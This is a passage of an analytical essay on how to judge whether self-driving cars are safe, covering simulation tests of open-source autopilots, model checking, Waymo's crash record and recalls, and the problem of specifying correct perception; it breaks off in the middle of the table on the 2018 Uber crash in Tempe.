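Here x is the agent, a is the action and N is the set of norms in the agent's knowledge base. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and "right" is true only if the norms permit the action. Sifakis does not hold the agent responsible if it does not know that the action is prohibited.

A roadside camera can show that the car crossed on red, which is the first half of the formula. To check the second half, an evaluator needs access to the car's knowledge, to find out whether its knowledge base contained the rule and whether its context model contained a red light at that moment. A neural network trained on recordings of human driving may have no stored rule to look up. Sifakis concludes that evaluators can attribute cognitive properties only to agents whose design makes their knowledge accessible, and that checking these properties in current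 AI systems seems extremely difficult, if not impossible.

Under the formula, ignorance is also an excuse. If a maker deleted the rule about red lights, the car could never knowingly break it. The formula is therefore better suited to sorting out causes after an incident than to approving a car for release. An assurance case would also need evidence that the knowledge base contains the right rules and that the car recognises when they apply.

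### The driving test

Sifakis considers it obvious that an AI system should not be allowed to drive just because it passes the standard driving test. Examiners assume that a human candidate has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules, is aware of what other drivers intend and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances. A short test is enough for humans because these abilities let them handle situations the test doesn't cover. For example, the examiner can be confident that a learner won't drive into a fallen tree, even if she never meets one during the test.

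According to Sifakis, an AI system that passes the same test has none of the four abilities. This is too strong as a general claim, because a car whose context model contains a pedestrian, her right of way and a forecast of her movements has at least a limited version of the first three. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that passing the test does not show that a car has the four abilities.

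The argument also concerns just one short test, and a maker can try out a car in far more situations than any learner driver will meet. To show that behavioural testing in general is not enough, Sifakis needs evidence that good results in many situations are a poor guide to results in others, even similar ones. He finds this evidence in experiments on what he calls rationality.

### Passing hard tests and failing easier ones

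For Sifakis, a rational agent chooses the best of its permitted options, treats logically equivalent situations alike, and passes easier tests if it passes harder ones. The last property is especially useful to testers because it could let them test only the hardest cases. For example, if a car can join a main road safely when another car is 90 metres away, it should also manage at 200 metres.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked whether four open-source autopilots behave this way. The four were Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots that come with the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL. The simulation software gave each autopilot the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, so the failures were not perception errors.

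The autopilots had to merge onto a main road at a yield sign, change lanes, cross a main road at a yield sign, and cross a junction with traffic lights. Except at the lights, a second car was approaching on the road or lane that the tested car had to enter. Another car was in front, beyond the point of conflict. Li and colleagues varied the tested car's speed and its distances from the other two, up to 320 metres.

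They took care not to blame an autopilot for an impossible situation. For each one, they worked out how quickly it accelerates and brakes, and then which starting positions allow a safe manoeuvre. When merging, the tested car must leave the approaching car enough room to brake:

B(v) + v × T ≤ x.

Here v is the speed limit, B(v) is the distance needed to brake from that speed, T is the time the tested car needs to reach the merging point, and x is the approaching car's distance from that point. When Apollo starts from a standstill at the merging point, T is zero. With a limit of 80 km/h, it can merge safely if the approaching car is at least 59.5 metres away.

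The table gives Apollo's results for a standing start, near the distance at which it begins to merge.

| Distance of approaching car | Car in front 5–30 m away | Car in front 35–85 m away | Car in front 90 m away or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 m | waits | waits | waits |
| 90 m | merges safely | waits | collides |
| 95 m | merges safely | merges safely | merges safely |

With the approaching car 90 metres away, Apollo merged safely when it had little room ahead, waited when it had more, and crashed when it had the most. In the crashes, Apollo set off just as the other car reached the merging point, and drove into that car's side.

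Random testing would rarely find this fault. The collisions occurred at 90 metres but not at 85 or 95, so the dangerous band is less than 10 metres wide. A tester who picked both distances at random from 0 to 320 metres would hit it at most about 2 per cent of the time.

Similar failures occurred elsewhere. Autoware, also starting from a standstill, waited when the approaching car was 200 metres away but usually collided with it when it was 205 metres away. At 10 metres per second, Apollo stayed in its lane when a car in the next lane was 55 metres behind. When that car was 60 metres behind, Apollo often moved over and the other car hit it. At the yield-sign crossing, Apollo waited for a car 80 metres away, but when the car was 120 metres away, Apollo moved into the junction and was still there when the other car came through.

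Some failures were simpler. In one test, the lights turned yellow while Apollo was stopped at the line. It set off every time, although cross traffic would get a green light five seconds later. Apollo takes five seconds to cover 20 metres from a standstill, so it could not clear the 24-metre junction in time.

### How far the experiments support Sifakis

More distance does not always make a situation easier, because the approaching car was also reacting to Apollo. When Apollo approached the merging point at 15 metres per second, it usually went first if the other car was 65 to 80 metres away, but gave way at 90 to 150 metres. In the closer cases, the other car had no time to shift sideways within its lane, so it stopped and let Apollo in. In the more distant cases, it shifted over and passed first. The other car's behaviour therefore partly explains a pattern that looks irrational on a chart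 of distances. The collisions from a standstill are harder to excuse, since Apollo could have waited, as it did when the distances were slightly different.

Sifakis cites the study as evidence that AI driving agents are not rational, and attributes this to their lack of understanding and common sense. However, the planning software in Apollo and Autoware is largely conventional code, and Li and colleagues could take the limits on acceleration and braking from explicit formulas. Engineers can therefore also produce irrational decisions by writing many reasonable rules that interact badly, so replacing a neural network with written rules will not by itself make a car consistent.

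The results also come from open-source software in a simulator and may not apply to commercial driverless cars. Autoware and Apollo can respond differently to the same situation, depending on how their modules share computing time. Li and colleagues switched this variation off to make their results reproducible, which may have made the tests too lenient.

In a larger follow-up, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots and similarly found that most lacked both rationality and a second property, determinacy. A car has determinacy if, whenever it can complete a manoeuvre from one state, it can also complete the manoeuvre from every state it passes through on the way.

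In the earlier study, Apollo needs 50 metres to brake from 20 metres per second. Partway through, it has slowed to 15 metres per second and has 20.4 metres left, which is enough. But if Apollo starts braking at 15 metres per second, it needs 31.7 metres. The same speed and distance can therefore lead to a safe stop or a crash, because Apollo builds up its braking force gradually. A tester who saw the first stop would be wrong to record 15 metres per second with 20.4 metres left as safe in general.

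Engineers can remove this particular inconsistency by including the current braking force in the description of the car's state, but testers then have another quantity to vary, which increases the number of combinations. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees of an autopilot's essential properties. They recommend that developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start.

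### Agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues have developed a way to make a system's decisions open to inspection. Its high-level decisions are made by a "rational agent", a program organised around beliefs, goals and intentions. In such a program, a belief is a stored statement about the situation, and a goal is something the agent has to bring about. A plan is a written instruction for pursuing a goal when certain beliefs hold, and an intention is a plan the agent has committed to.

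Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, explain why certifiers might want to examine how a system decides. A car may break the speed limit because it has an incorrect belief about the limit, or because it believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. In the second case, it is following a policy that its makers chose and a regulator can forbid. Fisher and colleagues note that German law at the time did not permit speeding even in life-threatening situations.

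Explicit plans also let engineers use model checking. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. It either confirms that a property holds in all of them or produces a sequence of events that violates it. A typical property is that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe.

### Checking a merging agent

In the merging scenario, for example, an agent waits at the yield sign with the goal of joining the main road. Perception updates two of the agent's beliefs: whether the approaching car is at least 60 metres away, and whether there is enough room ahead. The agent's first plan is to commit to merging if it believes both are true. Its second plan is to drive out once committed.

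The engineers want to prove that the agent never drives out unless it believes, at that moment, that the approaching car is at least 60 metres away. The model checker lets the two beliefs change in any way at every step and finds a violation. The approaching car seems far enough away, so the agent commits to driving out. At the next update the car is too close, but the agent has already committed and drives out.

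The engineers add a plan that cancels the commitment if either belief becomes false. This plan takes priority over driving out. The agent can be waiting, committed or merging, and each belief can be true or false, which gives 12 combinations. Over ten updates, the beliefs could change in about a million ways. The model checker covers all of them by examining the 12 combinations and the steps between them. It now finds no violation, which is firmer evidence than any amount of ordinary testing could provide.

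However, the proof covers only this property, and an agent that waited at the sign for ever would also satisfy it. The engineers need a second property, for example that the agent eventually merges if both beliefs stay true. Sifakis similarly distinguishes invariant goals, which a system must respect at all times, from transient goals, which it has to achieve. People still have to choose the properties. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that such tools could check.

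### Proofs and false beliefs

The proof covers what the agent does with its beliefs, not whether they are true, so the objection to guards that rely on the main system's context model applies here too. If perception overstates the approaching car's distance, the agent may drive out when that car is too close to stop.

The merging proof depends on several assumptions of this kind. One is that the agent's information is current. At 80 km/h, the approaching car travels 2.2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the information is that old, a car reported at 60 metres may be at 57.8, less than the 59.5 metres it needs to brake. Another is that the approaching car obeys the speed limit. At 100 km/h, with similar braking, it would need about 93 metres. In either case, the proof would still be valid but the manoeuvre would not be safe.

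Defenders of the method can reply that engineers can use the proof to work out what they need from perception. If perception may overstate distances by up to 10 per cent and its information may be up to a tenth of a second old, they can raise the threshold to 68 metres. The safety case then needs evidence that the errors stay within these limits, which is a narrower claim than saying the whole car merges safely.

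The reply works less well when perception misses a car, because no threshold applies to an object that isn't in the context model. In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues recommend that when no car is visible on the main road, an autopilot should assume that one is just out of sight and approaching at the speed limit. This precaution covers a car hidden by a bend, but not one in plain view that the detector has missed.

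### Performance and the hybrid design

Explicit agents may also drive worse than learned ones. These older agents choose plans from a library that their developers wrote in advance, so they may have no suitable plan for a situation the developers did not foresee. Developers can make them cautious in such cases, but a car that often stops for no clear reason is a nuisance and a hazard.

Sifakis's own architecture avoids the fixed library by computing plans while the system runs. The system builds a tree of possible futures, alternating between its actions and the responses of its surroundings. With three actions and four responses to consider at each step, ten steps give about 62 billion futures, so a real planner has to look fewer steps ahead or ignore most of them. Computing plans during driving also makes model checking harder, since engineers cannot check every plan beforehand. They would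 have to verify the method that produces the plans or check each plan just before the car uses it, for instance against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022), which continues earlier work with Assaf Marron, Sifakis and Harel argue that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional engineering based on explicit models. They also reject systems that learn the whole path from sensor data to commands, because nobody can explain the results well enough for critical uses. They propose a "hybrid design" that combines learned and model-based parts, seeking a compromise between performance and trustworthiness.

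In their architecture, perception usually consists of neural networks, and decision-making uses an explicit model. At the yield sign, perception would identify the approaching car and measure its position and speed. A function called "reflection" would place the car in a model of the surroundings, using stored knowledge such as the top speed and acceleration of that type of car. Goal management would then select goals compatible at that moment, perhaps avoiding a collision and joining the road. Planning would calculate the commands for steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle might take about a tenth of a second.

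This uses learning where engineers have no good substitute for it and keeps the decisions open to inspection. Sifakis also argues against relying on learning for planning because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, normally maximises the average reward. A system can achieve a high average and still break a safety rule on rare occasions, especially in situations that did not occur during training.

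The hybrid design still needs testing. Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a complete system. The design also needs a planner that is consistent in practice, and the largely conventional planning in Apollo and Autoware was not. Sifakis describes using explicit knowledge to make up for weak safety guarantees only as a possible approach.

### Whether behaviour is enough

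Critics of the cognitive view can argue that safety concerns only what a car does. Whether a car hits a pedestrian or stops for her, the soundness of its reasons doesn't change the outcome for her. On this view, cognitive properties may matter for blame, but not for deciding whether a car may use the road.

Several of Sifakis's own positions support this argument. He classes safety as a behavioural property. He counts autopilots among "technical systems", whose correct outputs engineers can define mathematically, unlike those of a chatbot. A Tesla driver died after Autopilot failed to recognise a truck, and Sifakis describes this as a safety failure that involved no ethical choice. He also regards it as a safety breach if a car built to obey red lights runs one. He doubts that a machine can be responsible in the human sense, since punishment would mean no more to it than a negative score.

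Knowing how a system decides is useful as evidence, even if only its behaviour matters in the end. Regulators approve a car based on tests that cover a tiny share of the situations it will meet. They need a reason to expect similar behaviour in the rest, and the tests can't provide one if passing one test is weak evidence that the car will pass the next. In an example from Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it go through without slowing down. It passes the test, but it would have done so even if it had never detected the light.

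A better behavioural test would deal with that case by turning the light yellow while the car can still stop and checking whether it brakes. Testers can also check consistency from outside by running pairs of scenarios in which one is clearly easier than the other. Sifakis holds that nobody can determine cognitive properties from external behaviour, but the experiments he cites as evidence against rationality used only external behaviour.

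Such experiments can show that a system is inconsistent more easily than they can show that it is consistent. If Li and colleagues had tested Apollo's standing start with the approaching car at 85 and 95 metres but not at 90, they would have recorded no collisions. An evaluator who could read Apollo's rule for deciding when to set off would not have to rely on testing the right distance.

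## Judging the system by its record in service

A fleet in daily use encounters whatever situations traffic produces, including narrow ranges of distance like the one in which Apollo crashed, and every crash goes on its record. Evaluators who rely on that record do not have to choose the right test situations or assume that a car that handles hard cases will also handle easy ones.

Service records also measure how many people get hurt, which is what people care about most. Using them requires no theory of how the car perceives or decides. An injury is counted whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian, planned with the wrong braking figure or slowed down in a way that a pedestrian misread. The count also includes injuries from kinds of accident that no team thought to list.

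The drawback is that serious crashes are rare, so a record has to be very long before anyone can learn much from it.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without one is about

e^(−rn).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A fleet therefore needs about 3/r miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is below r, which is the 3/n rule for error-free trials applied to miles.

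In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

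One death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million, and two would raise it to 578 million. A company that wanted to show its cars were ten times safer than people would need 2.75 billion miles without a death.

Sifakis gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour for safety-critical tasks and says that AI components cannot currently achieve it. At 30 mph, the death rate for human driving is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so his figure is about 30 times stricter. Demonstrating it would take 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one vehicle or eight and a half years for 4,000 vehicles running continuously.

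Less severe crashes are more common, so evaluators can draw conclusions about them much sooner. If human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs to drive only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest published record belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo itself compares their record with that of human drivers, using methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. Its crash data come from reports required by US law, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis.

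Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They raise the human injury rate to account for a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, but make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Researchers then adjust the human benchmark for where Waymo drives. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 in its centre. If they do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi does 75 per cent of its driving in the centre, a fairer benchmark is 5, the average for people driving the same mix of streets.

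| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

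### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison with a different method. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75 per cent.

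The two studies agree that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they use very different human injury crash rates for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, or about 1.9 after the correction for unreported crashes, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Most of the gap is probably because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two studies' figures nearly match after the same correction.

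Using the lower figure for San Francisco would reduce the overall drop in injury crashes from 82 per cent to about 71, because the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. The lower figure still supports the conclusion that Waymo does better, but the size of the difference depends on which human driving is judged comparable.

Empty cars also affect the comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that its rate of airbag crashes is also far below the rate for human drivers.

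Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed this objection by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims, even when compared with people driving recent models. No similar study compares Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Teoh and colleagues add that a fleet is not necessarily "safe" because it has a lower crash rate than people do.

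Evaluators cannot do even this much for other companies, because US law requires them to report crashes but not mileage, and most publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies with the mix for human drivers, but this does not show how often the vehicles crash.

### Deaths

Although Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, it does not claim a lower death rate than human drivers. It says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

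The IIHS figures help to explain why. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 involvements over the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

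At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal, unless some police reports are still missing. If all three were fatal, that would still be weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate, because an average human fleet would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but means that a few deaths may be weak evidence of how well the cars drive.

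### School buses, floods and closed freeways

A fleet can have few crashes and still repeatedly do something dangerous. In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before. Schools in Austin eventually recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six.

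NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses, or began to, and then set off while the buses' lights were still flashing. The cars had detected the buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the software not to hold up buses, and that the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move on.

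Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said its cars now handled school buses better than people do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents that month. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the violations happened after the update. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

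None of these violations appears in the crash table, because Waymo reported no collisions from them. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta would cause 0.0025 injuries on average. A serious flaw of this sort could therefore go unnoticed in the injury figures for years.

Other recalls followed in 2026. In April an empty car slowed but did not stop for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes. In June it recalled 3,871 because cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026).

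The June recall did not solve the problem. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying its cars posed an "imminent hazard" there. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three robotaxis had entered the same active construction closure, despite the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic.

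Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes doesn't show whether its cars are safe on freeways. Even on surface streets, an average can't show whether the car did well in a particular crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The collision counts as one injury crash in the statistics, whether a careful driver would have avoided the child or hit the child much harder.

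### New software and new places

Strictly speaking, a record applies only to the system that produced it, and Waymo changes its software often. Its fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the recall for the school bus flaw covers software beginning with a release on 20 August. If that release introduced the flaw, as the recall suggests, those earlier miles could not have revealed it.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separate results for each would be too uncertain. The fleet's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, an increase of nearly 4 million a week. At that pace, a new version would need just under four weeks without a serious injury to show that it does better than human drivers on that measure. To show the same for fatal crashes, it would need about eight months without one, based on the human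 rate that Teoh and colleagues found, and Waymo will usually have replaced it by then.

Waymo therefore decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using a safety case that argues for the absence of unreasonable risk. Its engineers break down the possible hazards, set criteria for accepting a release and test each new version against them. They use the crash record only afterwards, to check whether this process works. So the company with the longest record still depends on the kinds of evidence that the other views of trustworthiness recommend. Outsiders can verify the crash data much more easily than the safety case, since Waymo publishes the data in full.

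Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where Waymo has yet to operate. In Austin, then a new city for Waymo, its crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human one, but this figure was based on only two crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow. A company that expands into a snowy city can't assume its average crash rate will hold there, because that average reflects the conditions in which its cars have already driven.

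### What simulated miles are worth

Companies can simulate billions of miles of driving without endangering anyone, and they can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the car fails to cope with one in every 1,000 of these cut-ins. The car then fails once every 10 million miles. Engineers who simulated 100,000 cut-ins would see about 100 failures, as many as they could expect in a billion miles on the road.

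The calculation still needs the frequency of cut-ins, which has to come from real traffic, and simulated drivers who behave like real ones. If real drivers cut in closer than the simulated ones and the car fails one time in 300, its true failure rate is more than three times the simulated rate, and more simulation will not reveal the error.

Simulation is therefore more useful for showing that a system is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. They measured about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a crash within 1,000 miles. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the system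 would still crash about 100 times as often as people. But if a car appeared to crash one-fifth as often as people and that estimate were ten times too low, the car would actually crash twice as often.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because the road record is too short to judge them. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it would not reveal a fault such as driving into construction zones.

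### The risk to the public

A fleet needs to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate its safety through its road record. A fleet no safer than human drivers would kill about three people over that distance. This driving is an experiment on public roads, and pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part.

Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled different release dates and found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is reasonable if the cars are in fact slightly safer. The record in service is too short to show this at first release, so the company needs other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some "learning by doing" for new technologies when society can tolerate some failures, but not when a failure could be irreversible for society.

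Regulators can limit the danger by letting a fleet grow in stages. After n miles without a serious failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n per mile, so if the fleet then doubles its total mileage, the next n miles should bring at most three failures on average. A fleet that starts with a million failure-free miles would reach 275 million in about eight doublings. If three expected deaths are too many for one stage, regulators can let the fleet add only 10 per cent each time, which lowers the limit to 0.3 per stage, but reaching 275 million then takes about 59 stages.

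Stages can also restrict where the cars drive, and a regulator can reverse a stage. California closed the freeways to Waymo but let it keep driving on surface streets. The company is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

### Counting earlier evidence

The 3/r rule ignores everything engineers learned about the car before its release. Evaluators could include that knowledge by using Bayes' rule, but they would first have to say how likely every possible failure rate was, and few could defend such detailed beliefs. Researchers in software reliability developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. Evaluators state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

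Suppose evaluators have confidence c, based on development records and tests, that a car's fatal crash rate is s or lower. They want to show that it is no higher than r, which is the larger number. In the worst case, the rate is exactly s if they are right and just above r if they are wrong. After n miles without a fatal crash, their confidence that the rate is at most r is at least

c e^(−sn) / (c e^(−sn) + (1 − c) e^(−rn)).

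If r is the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and s is a tenth of it, evaluators who start out 90 per cent confident reach 95 per cent after about 76 million miles. Those who start at 80 per cent need about 159 million, and those who start at 50 per cent need 300 million. The last figure is higher than the 275 million that the simple rule requires because the method treats all the evaluators' doubts so pessimistically.

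This makes good earlier evidence valuable and gives process records, guards and perception tests a definite role in judging a service record. The number of miles required also depends heavily on the starting figure. Evaluators who claim 90 per cent confidence based on a company's assurances will approve the car after about a quarter of the miles they would otherwise need, and they can't use the formula to check whether that confidence was justified.

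The same approach can help with a software update if evaluators can justify confidence that the new version is no worse. They should not assume this, given what happened with the school buses.

### Warnings before anyone is hurt

Evaluators can assess a system before it injures anyone by counting leading indicators, events such as near misses, hard braking and traffic violations that are more common than crashes and tend to precede them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest monitoring near misses in systems that are too important to fail, so that people can step in early. In the investigations of Waymo, NHTSA acted on illegal passes and California on incursions into construction zones before either had led to a reported injury.

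Someone has to collect these events, though. School districts found many of the bus violations, and a city without such records might have found few. Even for crashes, the US system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion, says IIHS president David Harkey in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicate reports and read hundreds of accounts, some of them heavily redacted. They want companies to report mileage every month for each location.

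An indicator is also useful only if evaluators know how it relates to harm, and the relationship for human drivers may not hold for a machine. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have one crash with a serious injury or death for about every 18 with any injury. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten this severe, but there were three. The human ratio overstated the danger in this case, but it would understate the danger of a system that seldom has minor collisions and occasionally fails to brake at high speed.

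## Can perception and deliberation be specified and checked separately?

A crash record lists an injury but doesn't show which part of the car caused it. Engineers who have to repair a car, or win approval for one that has no crash record yet, would like to check perception and deliberation separately. A part is easier to test than a whole car, and a carmaker could replace its planner without retesting its cameras.

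Perception and deliberation can be checked separately only if someone can specify the correct output of each in advance and engineers can read what passes between them. Critics doubt that anyone can specify those outputs in advance for an open street. Newer driving systems may not meet the second condition, because they use a single learned model to turn camera images into a planned path.

### Working backwards from the planner

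Rueß and Burton describe how separate checking could work in principle. Engineers define a set S of safe situations, then work out which context models lead the planner and the brakes to keep the car within S. They write this set as wp(controller)(S), where "wp" stands for "weakest precondition", the loosest condition that is still good enough. The requirement on perception is then

for every x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S).

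In other words, whenever the car starts from a safe situation, perception must produce a context model on which the planner acts safely.

The car that needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road might have a planner that starts braking when the context model puts the crossing 35 metres away. The car stops in time if the true distance is then at least 31 metres, so perception may overstate the distance by up to just under 13 per cent. The perception team can test whether perception stays within this limit without knowing anything else about the planner.

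If the company later replaces the planner, the old evidence still holds as long as the new planner is safe with every context model that was good enough for the old one. A planner that waits until 33 metres fails this condition because it tolerates an error of only 6 per cent. Rueß and Burton print the condition the other way round, and under that version such a planner would wrongly pass. They describe these ideas as initial and want engineers to stress-test them on real systems.

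### The specification gap

Distance is easy to specify because an engineer can measure the right answer. It is much harder to specify what counts as a pedestrian. The word might cover someone pushing a bicycle, riding a scooter, sitting in a wheelchair, lying in the road or climbing out of a parked car. Each case has a sensible answer, but nobody can list all the cases, let alone express the answers as a rule about pixels.

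Developers therefore use labelled images in place of a written requirement. Engineers can check whether a network's outputs match the labels, and Rueß and Burton note that they may not, even on the training images. But engineers can't use the same images to check whether the labels express what they wanted. If the labellers marked everyone with a bicycle as a cyclist, a network is scored as correct when it classifies a woman pushing a bicycle as a cyclist.

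Deliberation has the same gap. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to "exercise all due care" and to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. A programmer can write a rule for slowing down once someone has decided how much and how early, but "due care" leaves the rest to the driver's judgement. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives formulas for following distances, but it doesn't specify how long a considerate driver waits for an old man who hesitates at the kerb. Rueß and Burton attribute part of the gap to giving machines decisions that people used to make using intuition or ethics.

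Checking a system against an incomplete specification can still catch serious errors. Rueß and Burton suggest, for example, that successive context models should be consistent with the laws of physics. Under this rule, software should not treat an object moving steadily across a road as stopped just because the object's label has changed, and engineers can require this without defining "pedestrian". The software in the Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, broke this rule several times in four seconds.

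### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Uber was testing a modified Volvo at night on a road with a 45 mph limit. A woman pushing a bicycle crossed in front of it, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel was looking down until about a second before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
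|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
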